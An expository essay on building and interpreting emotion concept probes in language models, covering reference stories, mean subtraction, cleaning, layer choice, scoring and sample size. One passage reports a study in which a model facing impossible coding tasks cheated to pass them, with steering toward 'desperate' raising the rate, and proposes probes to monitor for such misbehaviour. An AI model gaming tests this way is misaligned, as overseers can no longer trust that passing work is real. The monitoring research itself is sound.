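# Do concept probes built from clear-cut examples still work on realistic conversations?

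## What a concept probe is and why the kind of text matters

A concept probe measures how strongly a concept, such as fear, shows up inside a language model as it processes text. To build one, researchers collect example texts that show the concept and record the numbers the model computes on them. The probe then scores new text by how closely its numbers resemble the recorded ones. Researchers have built probes in roughly this way for emotions, factuality and ethics. The example texts are usually short, explicit and written for the purpose, but most of the texts people want to score, especially conversations between a user and an AI assistant, are long and mixed and leave much unsaid.

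Suppose a bank builds a fear probe from short stories about frightened characters and runs it over a long support chat. The score stays flat for eight turns and jumps at turn nine. The jump shows only that the model's internal numbers are more like those it computes on the fear stories than they were at turn eight. A frightened customer could cause that, but so, perhaps, could a calm customer who pastes in a threatening scam email, an assistant about to warn of fraud, or a chat that has grown longer than any of the stories. To tell these causes apart, we need to know something about where the score comes from.

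### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. An activation is that list for one token at one layer. Layers also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of turn nine can depend on a remark in turn two. A 3,000-token chat with a 60-layer model produces 180,000 activations, and the builder of a probe has to decide which to read. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mostly read a single layer about two-thirds of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

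One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers who build probes usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further a point lies along it, the more of the concept is present. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trace the idea to early neural networks and to word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Sofroniew and colleagues offer a plausible reason why a system that learned to predict text would have a direction for an emotion such as fear. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so some record of the character's state helps in predicting what comes next. However, some concepts may not correspond to a direction.

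The plainest kind of probe needs only averages. The labelled example texts form the reference set. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean activation on the texts about concept $c$, and $\bar{\mu}$ for the mean over all the concepts in the set. The concept direction is

$$v_c = \mu_c - \bar{\mu}.$$

The subtraction takes out what the texts have in common, for instance that all of them are short stories in English. The probe score of a new activation $h$ is then either its cosine similarity to the concept direction or its projection onto it:

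$$\cos(h, v_c) = \frac{h \cdot v_c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v_c \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{proj}(h, v_c) = \frac{h \cdot v_c}{\lVert v_c \rVert}.$$

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the length of the activation vector, while the projection scales with it. For example, in two dimensions with $v_c = (3, 4)$, the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ both have a cosine of 1, but their projections are 5 and 10. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether the fear score rose in the same chat if one used the cosine and the other used the projection. On either measure, a score of zero means that the activation has no component along the direction from the average emotional story to the average fear story, which doesn't show that fear is absent.

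A trained probe gets its direction by fitting to labelled activations. Logistic regression, a common choice, assigns each activation $h$ a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probes to activations on the word "Yes" or "No" after questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, labelled by whether the answer was true. Fitting finds whatever best separates the labelled cases, which may be an accidental pattern in the data rather than the concept. Averaging also picks up accidental patterns, but it doesn't favour the ones that separate the cases best.

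Sofroniew and colleagues trained a fifteen-emotion classifier on dialogues. It beat chance comfortably on held-out dialogues of the same kinds, but the natural documents to which it gave the highest scores held little discernible emotion. Its task was harder than that of their story-based probes because it also had to detect emotions that a character hides or never voices. The result is therefore more a warning about trained probes than a fair comparison of the two methods.

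### Clear-cut text and text in use

Prototypical input is text that shows a concept plainly and little else, such as a paragraph about a man hiding from a burglar. The term comes from research on how people form categories. *The hinterland of emotions* (Steidl, Batliner and colleagues, 2009) defines a prototype as "a salient, central member of a category" and applies the idea to emotions. Anger and joy are central, while interest, tiredness, and weak or mixed cases are at the edge. Naturalistic input is text as it occurs in use, here mainly multi-turn conversations between a user and an assistant. The two kinds of input differ in at least six ways, any of which could change a probe's score.

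| | Prototypical input | Naturalistic input |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a paragraph | Many turns, sometimes thousands of tokens |
| Explicitness | Emotion obvious from the scene | Emotion often implicit, or hidden |
| Mixture | One concept, on purpose | Several at once, often weak, amid neutral matter |
| Speakers | A narrator and a main character | User, assistant and the people they mention |
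| Author | Often a language model, on request | A person for the user's turns, a model for the assistant's |
| Format | Running prose | Markers at the start of each speaker's turn |

Conversations also differ in who wrote the assistant's turns. In an on-policy conversation, the model under study wrote them. A replayed conversation comes from another model or from a script, and the analyst feeds it to the model under study as though that model had taken part.

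Explicitness is probably the hardest of the six to reason about. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great, has just taken Tylenol and wants more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the score for "terrified" rose in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message. The user isn't terrified, so the score most likely tracked the danger of the situation. Stories about terrified characters contain both danger and terror, so a reference set of such stories can't be used to separate the two.

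Most everyday text and speech also expresses little emotion. Steidl and colleagues worked with recordings of German children giving orders to a robot dog that sometimes disobeyed. Five labellers marked 48,401 words for emotion. A majority chose anger for 84 words, joy for 101 and neutral for 39,169. For 4,707 words, there was no majority label.

Speech researchers faced the gap between clear-cut and realistic material long before language models, because much of their data came from actors performing one pure emotion at a time. In *How to find trouble in communication*, Batliner, Fischer and colleagues (2003) applied the same melody and rhythm features to controlled recordings and to people who believed they were talking to an automatic system. The closer the setting came to real use, the less reliably the features indicated emotion. In *Detecting User Engagement in Everyday Conversations*,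 a classifier for five emotions reached 75% accuracy on acted speech and 51% on spontaneous speech. The acted test used speakers from the training data and the spontaneous test used new speakers, so acting explains at most part of the drop. The useful cues also seem to differ. In *Comparing Feature Sets for Acted and Spontaneous Speech*, Vogt and André selected the most informative of more than 1,000 acoustic features for each kind of speech and got significantly different sets. *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion* (2019) found a similar result with a neural network. However, in *Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition In Speech* (2017), one classifier did better on spontaneous speech (73.0%) than on scripted speech (56.8%). These results are a reason to test a probe on realistic material, but they don't prove that it will fail there.

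Some early evidence for emotion probes in language models is encouraging. Sofroniew and colleagues searched a large collection of documents and chats and found that the passages with the highest scores illustrated the right emotion. But the highest-scoring passages in a large collection are likely to be its clearest cases, so this result gives little evidence about how the probes perform on ordinary text, such as the ninth turn of a support chat.

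### Three questions to ask of a score

Developers already use such scores, or propose to. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the research paper, suggests tracking desperation and panic during training and deployment as an early warning of misbehaviour. The suggestion is based on experiments with coding tasks that no legitimate solution could pass. The score for "desperate" rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution passed. The researchers also tried steering (adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs). Steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less.

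Anthropic also used emotion probes to describe the apparent emotional state of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The readings suggested to Anthropic that this model represents its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models did. A representation of an emotion concept does not show that the model feels anything, and Anthropic declines to treat the readings as evidence for or against experience. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic analyzed internal activations with a tool that translates them into short verbal descriptions, instead of emotion probes.

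Anyone who relies on a probe outside its reference set needs to know whether its scores still rank cases correctly, whether a given score still means the same thing, and whether the scores measure the concept the probe is named for. A probe can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case (say, a turn that expresses fear) scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose frightened stories score around 0.10 and calm ones around 0.02, while frightened turns in support chats score around 0.03 and calm turns around −0.05. The ranking is equally good in both, but a threshold of 0.06 chosen on the stories would flag no turns in the chats. Even when the ranking is good, most flags can be wrong if positive cases are rare. In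 the earlier example of the children and the robot dog, a detector that caught nine in ten angry words and wrongly flagged one in twenty of the other words would flag about 76 angry words and some 2,400 others.

A probe's reading can only be interpreted against a baseline. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic subtracted the readings on plain factual questions, so zero represented an ordinary request. On a set of 90 questions about the model's circumstances, the sadness score was 0.014, and it fell to 0.007 when the questions had a positive slant. Anthropic could call this change minor only because it had readings on messages from distressed users for comparison. A baseline can also stop being valid partway through a conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about a model's consciousness, true and false answers on that topic swapped sides along a direction for factuality,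 so the same reading meant something different late in the conversation than at the start. Answers to unrelated questions stayed roughly where they were.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score measures the named concept rather than something that merely goes with it. This was a concern with the Tylenol message, where a score for terror might have reflected danger instead. A case from the Mythos Preview card is harder to settle. Anthropic had a second language model judge how much emotion the model's answers about its circumstances expressed, and compared those ratings with the probe scores. The two agreed only loosely, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.46. In one answer, the model described something that functions like resistance but was not exactly distress. The judge rated the answer 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, but its probe score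 for depression-related concepts was two standard deviations above the mean. The activations may have held more distress than the wording expressed, or the probe may have responded to distress as a topic, as it would in a story, and the score alone cannot show which.

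## Building a probe from reference examples

A probe's score can reflect anything that the texts about one concept have in common and the other reference texts lack. Much of what a probe measures therefore depends on which texts the builder chooses and what the builder subtracts from their activations. The most fully described procedure is the one Sofroniew and colleagues used to build 171 emotion probes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not release the stories they used as reference texts, so Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set from the same prompt. He then applied the procedure to Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, and had to decide several details that the original paper doesn't specify.

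### From stories to a direction

The procedure starts with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude itself to write paragraph-length stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. They used 100 topics and asked for 12 stories per topic and emotion, which gives 1,200 stories for each emotion and 205,200 in all. They checked the stories by reading ten for each of thirty emotions. Hollowell repeated this check on the new set and judged that 298 of 300 stories clearly showed the intended emotion. One of the two failures was meant to show perplexity but depicted guilt. Hollowell judged all 300 alone, so the check doesn't show how often a second reader would agree. None of the 300 stories contained the word for its intended emotion, so a probe built on such stories can't work just by detecting that word.

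The model then reads each story, and the builder averages its activations from the 50th token to the end. For a story of $T$ tokens with activation $h_t$ at token $t$, the average is

$$a = \frac{1}{T-49}\sum_{t=50}^{T} h_t.$$

The average excludes the first 49 tokens because the emotion may not be apparent yet. Averaging over the rest smooths out differences between individual tokens, such as "door" and a comma. It also gives every story the same weight, regardless of length.

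The mean of these averages over an emotion's 1,200 stories is the $\mu_c$ in the concept direction $v_c = \mu_c - \bar\mu$. A simple additive model shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose the average for story $i$, on topic $k$ and emotion $c$, is

$$a_{cki} = m + t_k + e_c + x_{ck} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m$ is whatever all the stories share (English, fiction, Claude's prose), $t_k$ comes from the topic and $e_c$ from the emotion. The term $x_{ck}$ comes from the pairing: if the writer has to fit terror into a story about cooking, a fire may break out in the kitchen. Every emotion appears with every topic equally often, so $m$ and the average topic effect are the same in every $\mu_c$, and they cancel. With so many stories, the noise mostly averages out, which leaves

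$$v_c \approx (e_c - \bar e) + (\bar x_c - \bar x).$$

The balanced design lets the topics cancel out, which they would not have done if the fear stories had all been about burglaries and the joy stories all about weddings. But it doesn't remove details that come with an emotion, such as the kitchen fires. If terror stories involve danger whatever their topic, danger becomes part of the direction for terror, which would explain the score on the Tylenol message.

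A made-up example with three dimensions makes the arithmetic visible. Let the mean activations be $(4, 1, 10)$ for joy, $(1, 4, 10)$ for sadness and $(1, 1, 10)$ for fear. Their mean is $(2, 2, 10)$, and the directions are

$$v_{\text{joy}} = (2, -1, 0), \quad v_{\text{sad}} = (-1, 2, 0), \quad v_{\text{fear}} = (-1, -1, 0).$$

The third coordinate becomes zero because all three emotions have the same large value there. The result also depends on which emotions are in the set. Without fear, the mean would be $(2.5, 2.5, 10)$, and the directions for joy and sadness would be $(1.5, -1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 1.5, 0)$. Because these are exact opposites, the sadness score would always be the negative of the joy score, and the scores could not distinguish sadness from a lack of joy.

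Sofroniew and colleagues found that their directions still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion, so they added a cleaning step. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They kept the leading components $u_1, \dots, u_k$, as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and removed them from each emotion's direction:

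$$\tilde v_c = v_c - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot v_c)\, u_i.$$

After this step, moving along any $u_i$ doesn't change the dot product with $\tilde v_c$. The reasoning is that neutral transcripts differ along these components without differing in emotion, so an emotion score should ignore them. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) applied the procedure to six versions of Gemma 2. He suggests that the components mostly encode word frequency, length and formatting, but he did not measure this.

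The effect of cleaning varies. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that it removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced fluctuations from token to token but left their qualitative findings unchanged. It made a much larger difference when Hollowell built emotion vectors from the fixed vector that a model assigns to each token before any layer runs. In the smallest base model, cleaning raised the correlation between the main axis of these vectors and human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is from 0.03 to 0.49. However, the correlation with ratings of arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) fell in all six models. Cleaning may have removed some real signal, or the earlier correlation may have been partly spurious.

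In the made-up example, if neutral transcripts varied mainly along the first coordinate, cleaning would set that coordinate to zero in every direction. Joy and fear would both become $(0, -1, 0)$, and no score could separate them. A builder can check for this by comparing the directions with one another before and after cleaning. Screening the neutral texts for emotion, as Hollowell did with his 500 dialogues, also helps, because cleaning is liable to remove any emotion that varies among them.

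Cleaning also leaves in place a large, constant difference between dialogues and stories. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, so it describes only how the neutral transcripts differ from one another. It therefore misses the constant difference, which is still present when someone scores a conversation.

### What else the reference texts share

Vocabulary is probably the hardest confound to design away. People in frightening stories hide, tremble and hold their breath, whatever the topic and whether or not the word "fear" appears. Hollowell built emotion vectors in one model from half of the topics and matched them to vectors from another model built on the other half. The correct emotion came first among 171 in 87 to 92% of cases, but a baseline that used only word counts from the stories, and no activations, was right in 88%. Deleting the names of the emotions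 made no difference. The high match rate is therefore not good evidence that the models share an abstract representation, because this test can't distinguish a representation of fear from a tally of the words that accompany it.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A classifier trained on the model's activations identified which of ten emotions a text was about in 63.6% of cases. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and guessing would give 10%. The activations add some information, but a classifier can get most of the above-chance accuracy from the words alone. A word-count baseline takes very little compute and gives the builder a score that the probe has to beat. The Tylenol test is a useful complement because the two versions of its message differed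 only in a single digit.

Like topic, a writing style cancels in the subtraction if it runs through all the stories, but remains if it goes with a particular emotion. If the writer uses clipped sentences for panic and long ones for nostalgia, the direction for panic will partly be a direction for clipped sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the highest-scoring parts of the stories were generally the passages that express the emotion or let the reader infer it. This is evidence against the probe responding to a trait that is present throughout a story, such as overall style, but not against it responding to danger, which tends to appear in the same passages as fear. Sofroniew and colleagues think that some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

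The length of the reference stories can cause two problems. If sad stories tend to be longer than angry ones, their averages include more activations from late in a text, so the direction for sadness partly reflects position in the text. Comparing story lengths across emotions would reveal this. The second problem affects all the emotions equally. The stories are only a paragraph long, so the reference set has no examples of ordinary activations 3,000 tokens into a conversation.

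The model that wrote the texts is also a confound. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write the stories that Claude then read, so the stories reflect what Claude associates with each emotion. Hollowell kept Claude as the writer and changed only the reader, to Gemma. As he points out, his result describes how Gemma represents emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction. But if Gemma wrote its own stories, a difference between the two models' probes could come from either the writing or the reading. Someone who needs a probe for a single model could build it twice, with texts from two different writers, and check whether the scores agree.

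Texts written by people don't share the habits of a single model. Bollepally and colleagues used short descriptions of real situations from a crowdsourced collection, 400 for each of ten emotions. But people choose what they write about, so topic correlates with emotion. Their example for "terrified" is about a tornado, and their example for "devastated" is "Passing of my mother." The second is too short to average from the 50th token onward, so the researchers averaged over the whole text. Some descriptions also state the feeling outright, such as one for "afraid" that begins "I was scared".

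The choice of emotions also matters. Eight of the ten are negative, so the subtracted mean is mostly a mean of negative texts, and the direction for "grateful" runs partly from unpleasant to pleasant. The model's replies to grateful users scored 0.07 higher for gratitude than the users' messages did, while its replies to furious users scored 0.27 lower for fury than those users' messages. A model that answers everyone politely might produce this pattern without expressing any gratitude.

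Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, controlled content more tightly by using a dataset of neutral sentences, each rewritten in several emotions. The versions differ in emotion but keep roughly the same subject, which prevents the fear examples from being mostly about burglaries and the joy examples mostly about weddings. This may control style less well, because a rewriter who keeps the subject has to convey emotion mostly through wording and punctuation. For example, rewriting a plain sentence about a late train to make it angry is likely to add exclamation marks and strong language.

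Reichman and colleagues also processed the activations differently, averaging them over the tokens of each sentence, subtracting the overall mean and applying a singular value decomposition. Like principal component analysis, this finds the directions of greatest variation. They kept a 50-dimensional space, trained linear classifiers in it and tested them on human-written text in several languages. The method relies on emotion being the largest systematic difference among the sentences. If the rewrites differ more in length or formality, the leading directions will include those as well.

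Dialogues are the closest to the conversations people want to score, and they include speaker markers and changes of turn. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write exchanges between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. Their probes for the current speaker's emotion gave broadly similar scores to the story-based probes. However, the two speakers' emotions are hard to separate in dialogues, since one speaker's anger tends to affect what the other says. Pairing emotions at random only partly corrects this.

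### Averages or a trained classifier

A builder who has the activations can average them or fit a classifier. Suppose the fear texts and the other texts differ by 2 on dimension A, where the standard deviation within each group is 2, and by 0.2 on dimension B, where it is 0.05. The difference between the means is $(2, 0.2)$, which points almost entirely along A. A classifier weighs the same differences by how reliable they are. If the values are normally distributed, the two dimensions are independent and the spread is the same in both groups, the best linear classifier gives dimension $j$ the weight

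$$w_j \propto \frac{\Delta_j}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference between the group means and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance within a group. This comes to $2/4 = 0.5$ for A and $0.2/0.0025 = 80$ for B, so the classifier relies almost entirely on B.

Whether that's good depends on what B is. If B is a faint but consistent sign of fear, the classifier detects something averaging would have missed. If it's a quirk of how the fear stories end, the classifier will do very well on held-out stories, which share the quirk, and badly on support chats, which don't. Accuracy on held-out reference texts looks the same in both cases. Sofroniew and colleagues' fifteen-emotion classifier got 83% of cases right in dialogues where a character with an unexpressed emotion talked about other people, and 39% where the character talked about a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. It did poorly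 on natural documents, which could not have been predicted from either figure.

Most fitting procedures penalize large weights, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Bollepally and colleagues tried one penalty that spreads the weight over many dimensions and another that sets many weights to zero. With the second penalty, the classifier dropped 63% of its weights and was still right in 60.9% of cases, against 63.6% with the first. Quite different sets of weights can evidently be about equally accurate on the same texts, and that accuracy gives little reason to expect one set to work better than another on other texts. Bollepally and colleagues sensibly combined the two methods, using the trained classifiers to choose a layer and averages to compute their scores.

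### Which layer to read

The choice of layer affects what the score measures. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user reports feeling an emotion with messages in which the user reports not feeling it. In the early layers, the score at the emotion word was about equally high for both. In the later layers, it stayed high for "feeling" and fell to nearly zero for "not feeling". They also compared two messages that described an anniversary party in identical words, one from someone whose marriage had been going well and one from someone whose marriage had been going badly. On the description of the party, the happiness score barely differed between the messages in the early layers, but a difference remained in the later layers. A probe on an early layer would mostly measure the emotional tone of individual words. Sofroniew and colleagues chose a layer about two-thirds of the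 way through the model because the activations there seem to represent the emotion relevant to what the model writes next.

Placing the probe two-thirds of the way through the model is a rule of thumb, and other criteria can give a different layer. Bollepally and colleagues chose the layer where their classifier did best, which was layer 11 of 28. Accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17 and declined toward the end. The two-thirds rule would have put the probe at layer 19, just past the best range. The results can differ because the layer where an emotion is easiest to identify isn't necessarily the one where it most affects the output.

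The exact choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell read layer 31 of 46, and the pattern of similarities between emotions was nearly identical from layer 27 to layer 34. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, Hollowell rounded the two-thirds point (17.33) down to layer 17 and also checked layer 18. In the base version, the correlation between the second main axis of the emotion vectors and human ratings of arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. This difference was almost as large as the apparent improvement from the smallest to the largest base model. It is therefore safer to compute the scores at a few neighbouring layers before drawing conclusions from any one of them.

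### Turning a new activation into a score

In the made-up example, suppose a turn in a dialogue has the activation $h = (3, 2, 12)$. The most obvious way to score it is to take its cosine with each emotion's mean activation, without subtracting anything. This gives 0.99 for joy, 0.97 for sadness and 0.99 for fear, so the turn appears to express all three emotions strongly. The dot product with the joy mean is $12 + 2 + 120 = 134$, and 120 of that comes from the third coordinate, which is the same for every emotion. Whenever activations share a large common component, raw cosines mostly measure that component, and the differences between emotions appear only in the second or third decimal place.

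There are several ways to subtract the common component, and they give different answers.

| What the cosine compares | Joy | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation and raw emotion means | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Raw activation and concept directions | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.28 |
| Activation minus reference mean $(2, 2, 10)$, and concept directions | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Activation minus dialogue baseline $(2.5, 2.5, 12)$, and concept directions | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.00 |

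Bollepally and colleagues used the concept directions but left the new activation as it was. This removes the third coordinate from the dot product but not from the length of $h$, which is in the denominator of the cosine, so all the scores are small. The average cosine in their study was 0.24 for users' messages and 0.13 for the model's replies. These low values don't show that the emotion was weak, because a large common component would also produce them. In a real model, the concept directions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the common component, so that component would add a constant to each score.

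Subtracting the reference mean from $h$ leaves $(1, 0, 2)$. The third coordinate is 2 because the dialogue has 12 there and the stories have 10. This difference might come from the dialogue's format or length. It is unrelated to emotion in this example, but it still pulls the cosines toward zero. Subtracting a baseline taken from ordinary dialogues, $(2.5, 2.5, 12)$, instead of the reference mean removes the difference and leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$.

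Joy scores higher than sadness in every row of the table, but the values depend on the baseline. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the turn for joy with one baseline but not the other. The full ranking also changes, with sadness above fear when the baseline is the reference mean and well below fear when it is the dialogue mean.

Projection responds to the baseline in a more predictable way. For any baseline $b$,

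$$\mathrm{proj}(h - b, v_c) = \mathrm{proj}(h, v_c) - \mathrm{proj}(b, v_c).$$

The last term is the same for every turn, so changing the baseline shifts all the fear scores in a conversation by the same amount, and the same turn still scores highest. Comparisons between emotions within a turn can change, because the shift differs between emotions. With a cosine, comparisons between turns can change too, because each turn's score is also divided by that turn's distance from the baseline.

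Once a baseline has been subtracted, this division also removes information about how far a turn is from that baseline. Take a second turn with the activation $(2.6, 2.4, 12)$, which is much closer to the dialogue baseline. Its cosine with joy is 0.95, the same as for the first turn, although its projection is only 0.13, compared with 0.67. A nearly neutral turn can thus get an extreme cosine score. Projection keeps the size, but an unusually long activation vector can then produce large scores on many concepts at once. For following one concept through a conversation, projection is usually safer, ideally with the cosine alongside it to catch these unusually long vectors.

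Dividing by the length of $v_c$ also matters because the vectors differ in length. Hollowell found that in Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for pleasant emotions tended to be longer. "Playful" and "kind" had some of the longest and "troubled" and "upset" some of the shortest, so a plain dot product would exaggerate scores for playfulness relative to scores for being upset.

### When there is almost nothing left after subtraction

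In an experiment by Hollowell, subtracting each model's mean activation greatly changed how similar two models' probe scores looked. At each of the three sizes of Gemma 2, he scored 500 neutral dialogues with the same 171 emotion probes in the base model and its instruction-tuned version. He averaged each probe's cosine over all the dialogues to get a profile of 171 numbers for each model. The profiles of the two versions correlated at 0.997 or higher at every size. When he subtracted each model's own mean activation before taking the cosines, the correlation fell to 0.83 for the smallest pair, −0.12 for the middle pair (9B) and 0.95 for the largest.

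The formula for the average explains how a near-perfect agreement can vanish. Averaged over $n$ dialogues with activations $h_i$, the cosine for concept $c$ is

$$\frac{v_c}{\lVert v_c \rVert} \cdot q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i - b}{\lVert h_i - b \rVert}.$$

All 171 numbers in a profile therefore come from the single vector $q$. Without any subtraction ($b = 0$), Hollowell found that $q$ had a norm of about 0.94. The norm would be 1 only if every dialogue pointed in exactly the same direction, and 0.94 implies an average cosine of about 0.88 between dialogues, so they were nearly parallel. The high correlations between the profiles came largely from this shared direction.

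When $b$ is the mean of the same 500 activations, the differences $h_i - b$ add up to zero, and $q$ is nonzero only because each difference is divided by its own length. The norm of $q$ fell to about 0.02, and a few dimensions in which the dialogues varied strongly determined most of what remained. In the 9B models, leaving out 21 such dimensions out of 3,584 raised the correlation from −0.12 to 0.96, and leaving out only the one with the highest variance raised it to 0.77. None of 200 random choices of 21 dimensions had the same effect. Profiles from two halves of the dialogues agreed closely within each model, so the result was not random noise.

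The correlation of −0.12 is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning rearranged how the 9B model represents emotion, and it doesn't show that subtracting a mean is a mistake. Subtracting a set's own mean still works for measuring how one dialogue differs from the others. But it removes nearly all of the set's average level of emotion, so measuring that level requires a baseline from separate texts. In either case, it's worth recomputing the scores without the highest-variance dimensions before anyone relies on the result, to check whether the conclusion depends on a handful of dimensions out of several thousand.

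Which separate texts to use depends on the comparison someone wants to make. With the mean of the reference stories as the baseline, a score of zero represents the level of emotion in an average emotional story, and few people reading a support chat want that comparison. Ordinary conversations in the same format are usually a better choice, but they contain emotion too. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the score for "loving" rose just before the assistant's reply in all eight situations they compared, including one where the user had called the assistant's last answer useless. A baseline built from such replies would subtract this usual warmth, so an assistant that was as warm as usual would score about zero.

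For some analyses, Sofroniew and colleagues converted the scores into standard deviations from the mean over more than 6,000 transcripts. This puts concepts whose scores vary by different amounts on the same scale, without changing the order of the turns for any one concept. A fear score of 2 then means that a turn scored unusually high compared with those transcripts. If those transcripts are mostly tests designed to put the model under pressure, the score wouldn't show whether a turn is unusual for a bank's support chats, so the bank would need to compute the mean and standard deviation on its own conversations.

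## How many reference examples are enough

A reference set can be too small or too narrow. A direction computed from only ten fear stories would change noticeably with a different ten, and adding more stories reduces this sampling noise. But if every story is about a burglary, a thousand more burglary stories only make the direction for fear of burglars more precise. The remaining error is a bias, and only other kinds of text reduce it.

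### Noise in the estimated direction

Let $v$ be the direction a builder would get from an unlimited supply of stories of the same sort, and let $D$ be its length. The activations of individual stories scatter around the mean for their emotion. Write $V$ for the total variance of that scatter, added up over all dimensions. The mean of $n$ independent stories then has an error $e$ with an expected squared length of $V/n$, and the cosine between the estimated direction $v + e$ and the true one is

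$$\cos(v + e, v) = \frac{D^2 + v \cdot e}{D \, \lVert v + e \rVert}.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to any given direction. The term $v \cdot e$ is therefore small, and the squared length of $v + e$ is close to $D^2 + V/n$. This leaves

$$\cos(v + e, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + V/(nD^2)}}.$$

To illustrate with an invented value, suppose $V = 25D^2$, so that a story typically lies five times as far from its emotion's mean as that mean lies from the average emotional story. The expected cosine is then 0.53 with 10 stories, 0.89 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,200. Reaching 0.95 takes about 230 stories, and reaching 0.99 takes more than five times as many. The formula also assumes that the stories are independent, that their scatter spreads over many dimensions, and that the subtracted mean has little error. The last assumption is reasonable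 with 171 emotions but not with three.

A builder can estimate $V/D^2$ for a real concept from how closely its examples agree with their mean. With $n = 1$, the formula gives the typical cosine between a single centred example and the true direction, about 0.2 in the illustration. Closer agreement implies a smaller $V/D^2$, so fewer examples are enough. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured agreement in a similar way on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose examples agreed more. Braun suspects that some of the unreliable behaviours don't correspond to any single direction, in which case no number of examples would produce a good direction.

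By the same arithmetic, directions estimated from small sets should be too long. The expected squared length is $D^2 + V/n$, so in the illustration the estimated direction is 1.87 times its true length with 10 stories and 1.12 times with 100. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes this pattern in steering experiments, where the raw difference between positive and negative cases shrank with more examples while steering improved. A long vector from a few texts is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the concept strongly.

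Research on concept activation vectors, which separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples, supports the $1/n$ rule. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild conditions that a vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They computed 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, for images, tables, text and image-text models, and the variance fell at about the predicted rate. Averaging gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. However, they kept the concept examples fixed, so their result describes only the noise from the random examples. In an emotion probe, examples of the emotion are usually scarcer than comparison texts. The derivation above covers the emotion examples for probes built from averages, but not for trained classifiers.

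Wenkmann and Garreau also looked at the share of inputs for which moving along the concept direction raised the model's score for a class. This share often stopped becoming more stable, because effects near zero kept switching between positive and negative even when the direction itself was very stable. A bank that reports the share of turns above a fear threshold could have a similar problem if many turns score close to the threshold.

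### Why nine stories can look like enough

Published reference sets vary widely in size. Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 stories per emotion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, used 125 per emotion, spread over 25 topics. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used only nine per emotion, but the main axis of its emotion vectors still correlated with human ratings of valence, or pleasantness, at up to 0.83 in one model and 0.76 in another. The correlation for Claude was 0.81.

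These correlations don't show that nine stories are enough for a fear probe, because a valence correlation uses all 171 emotions at once and depends only on where each emotion falls on a single axis. With $V = 25D^2$, nine stories give a direction with an expected cosine of only 0.51.

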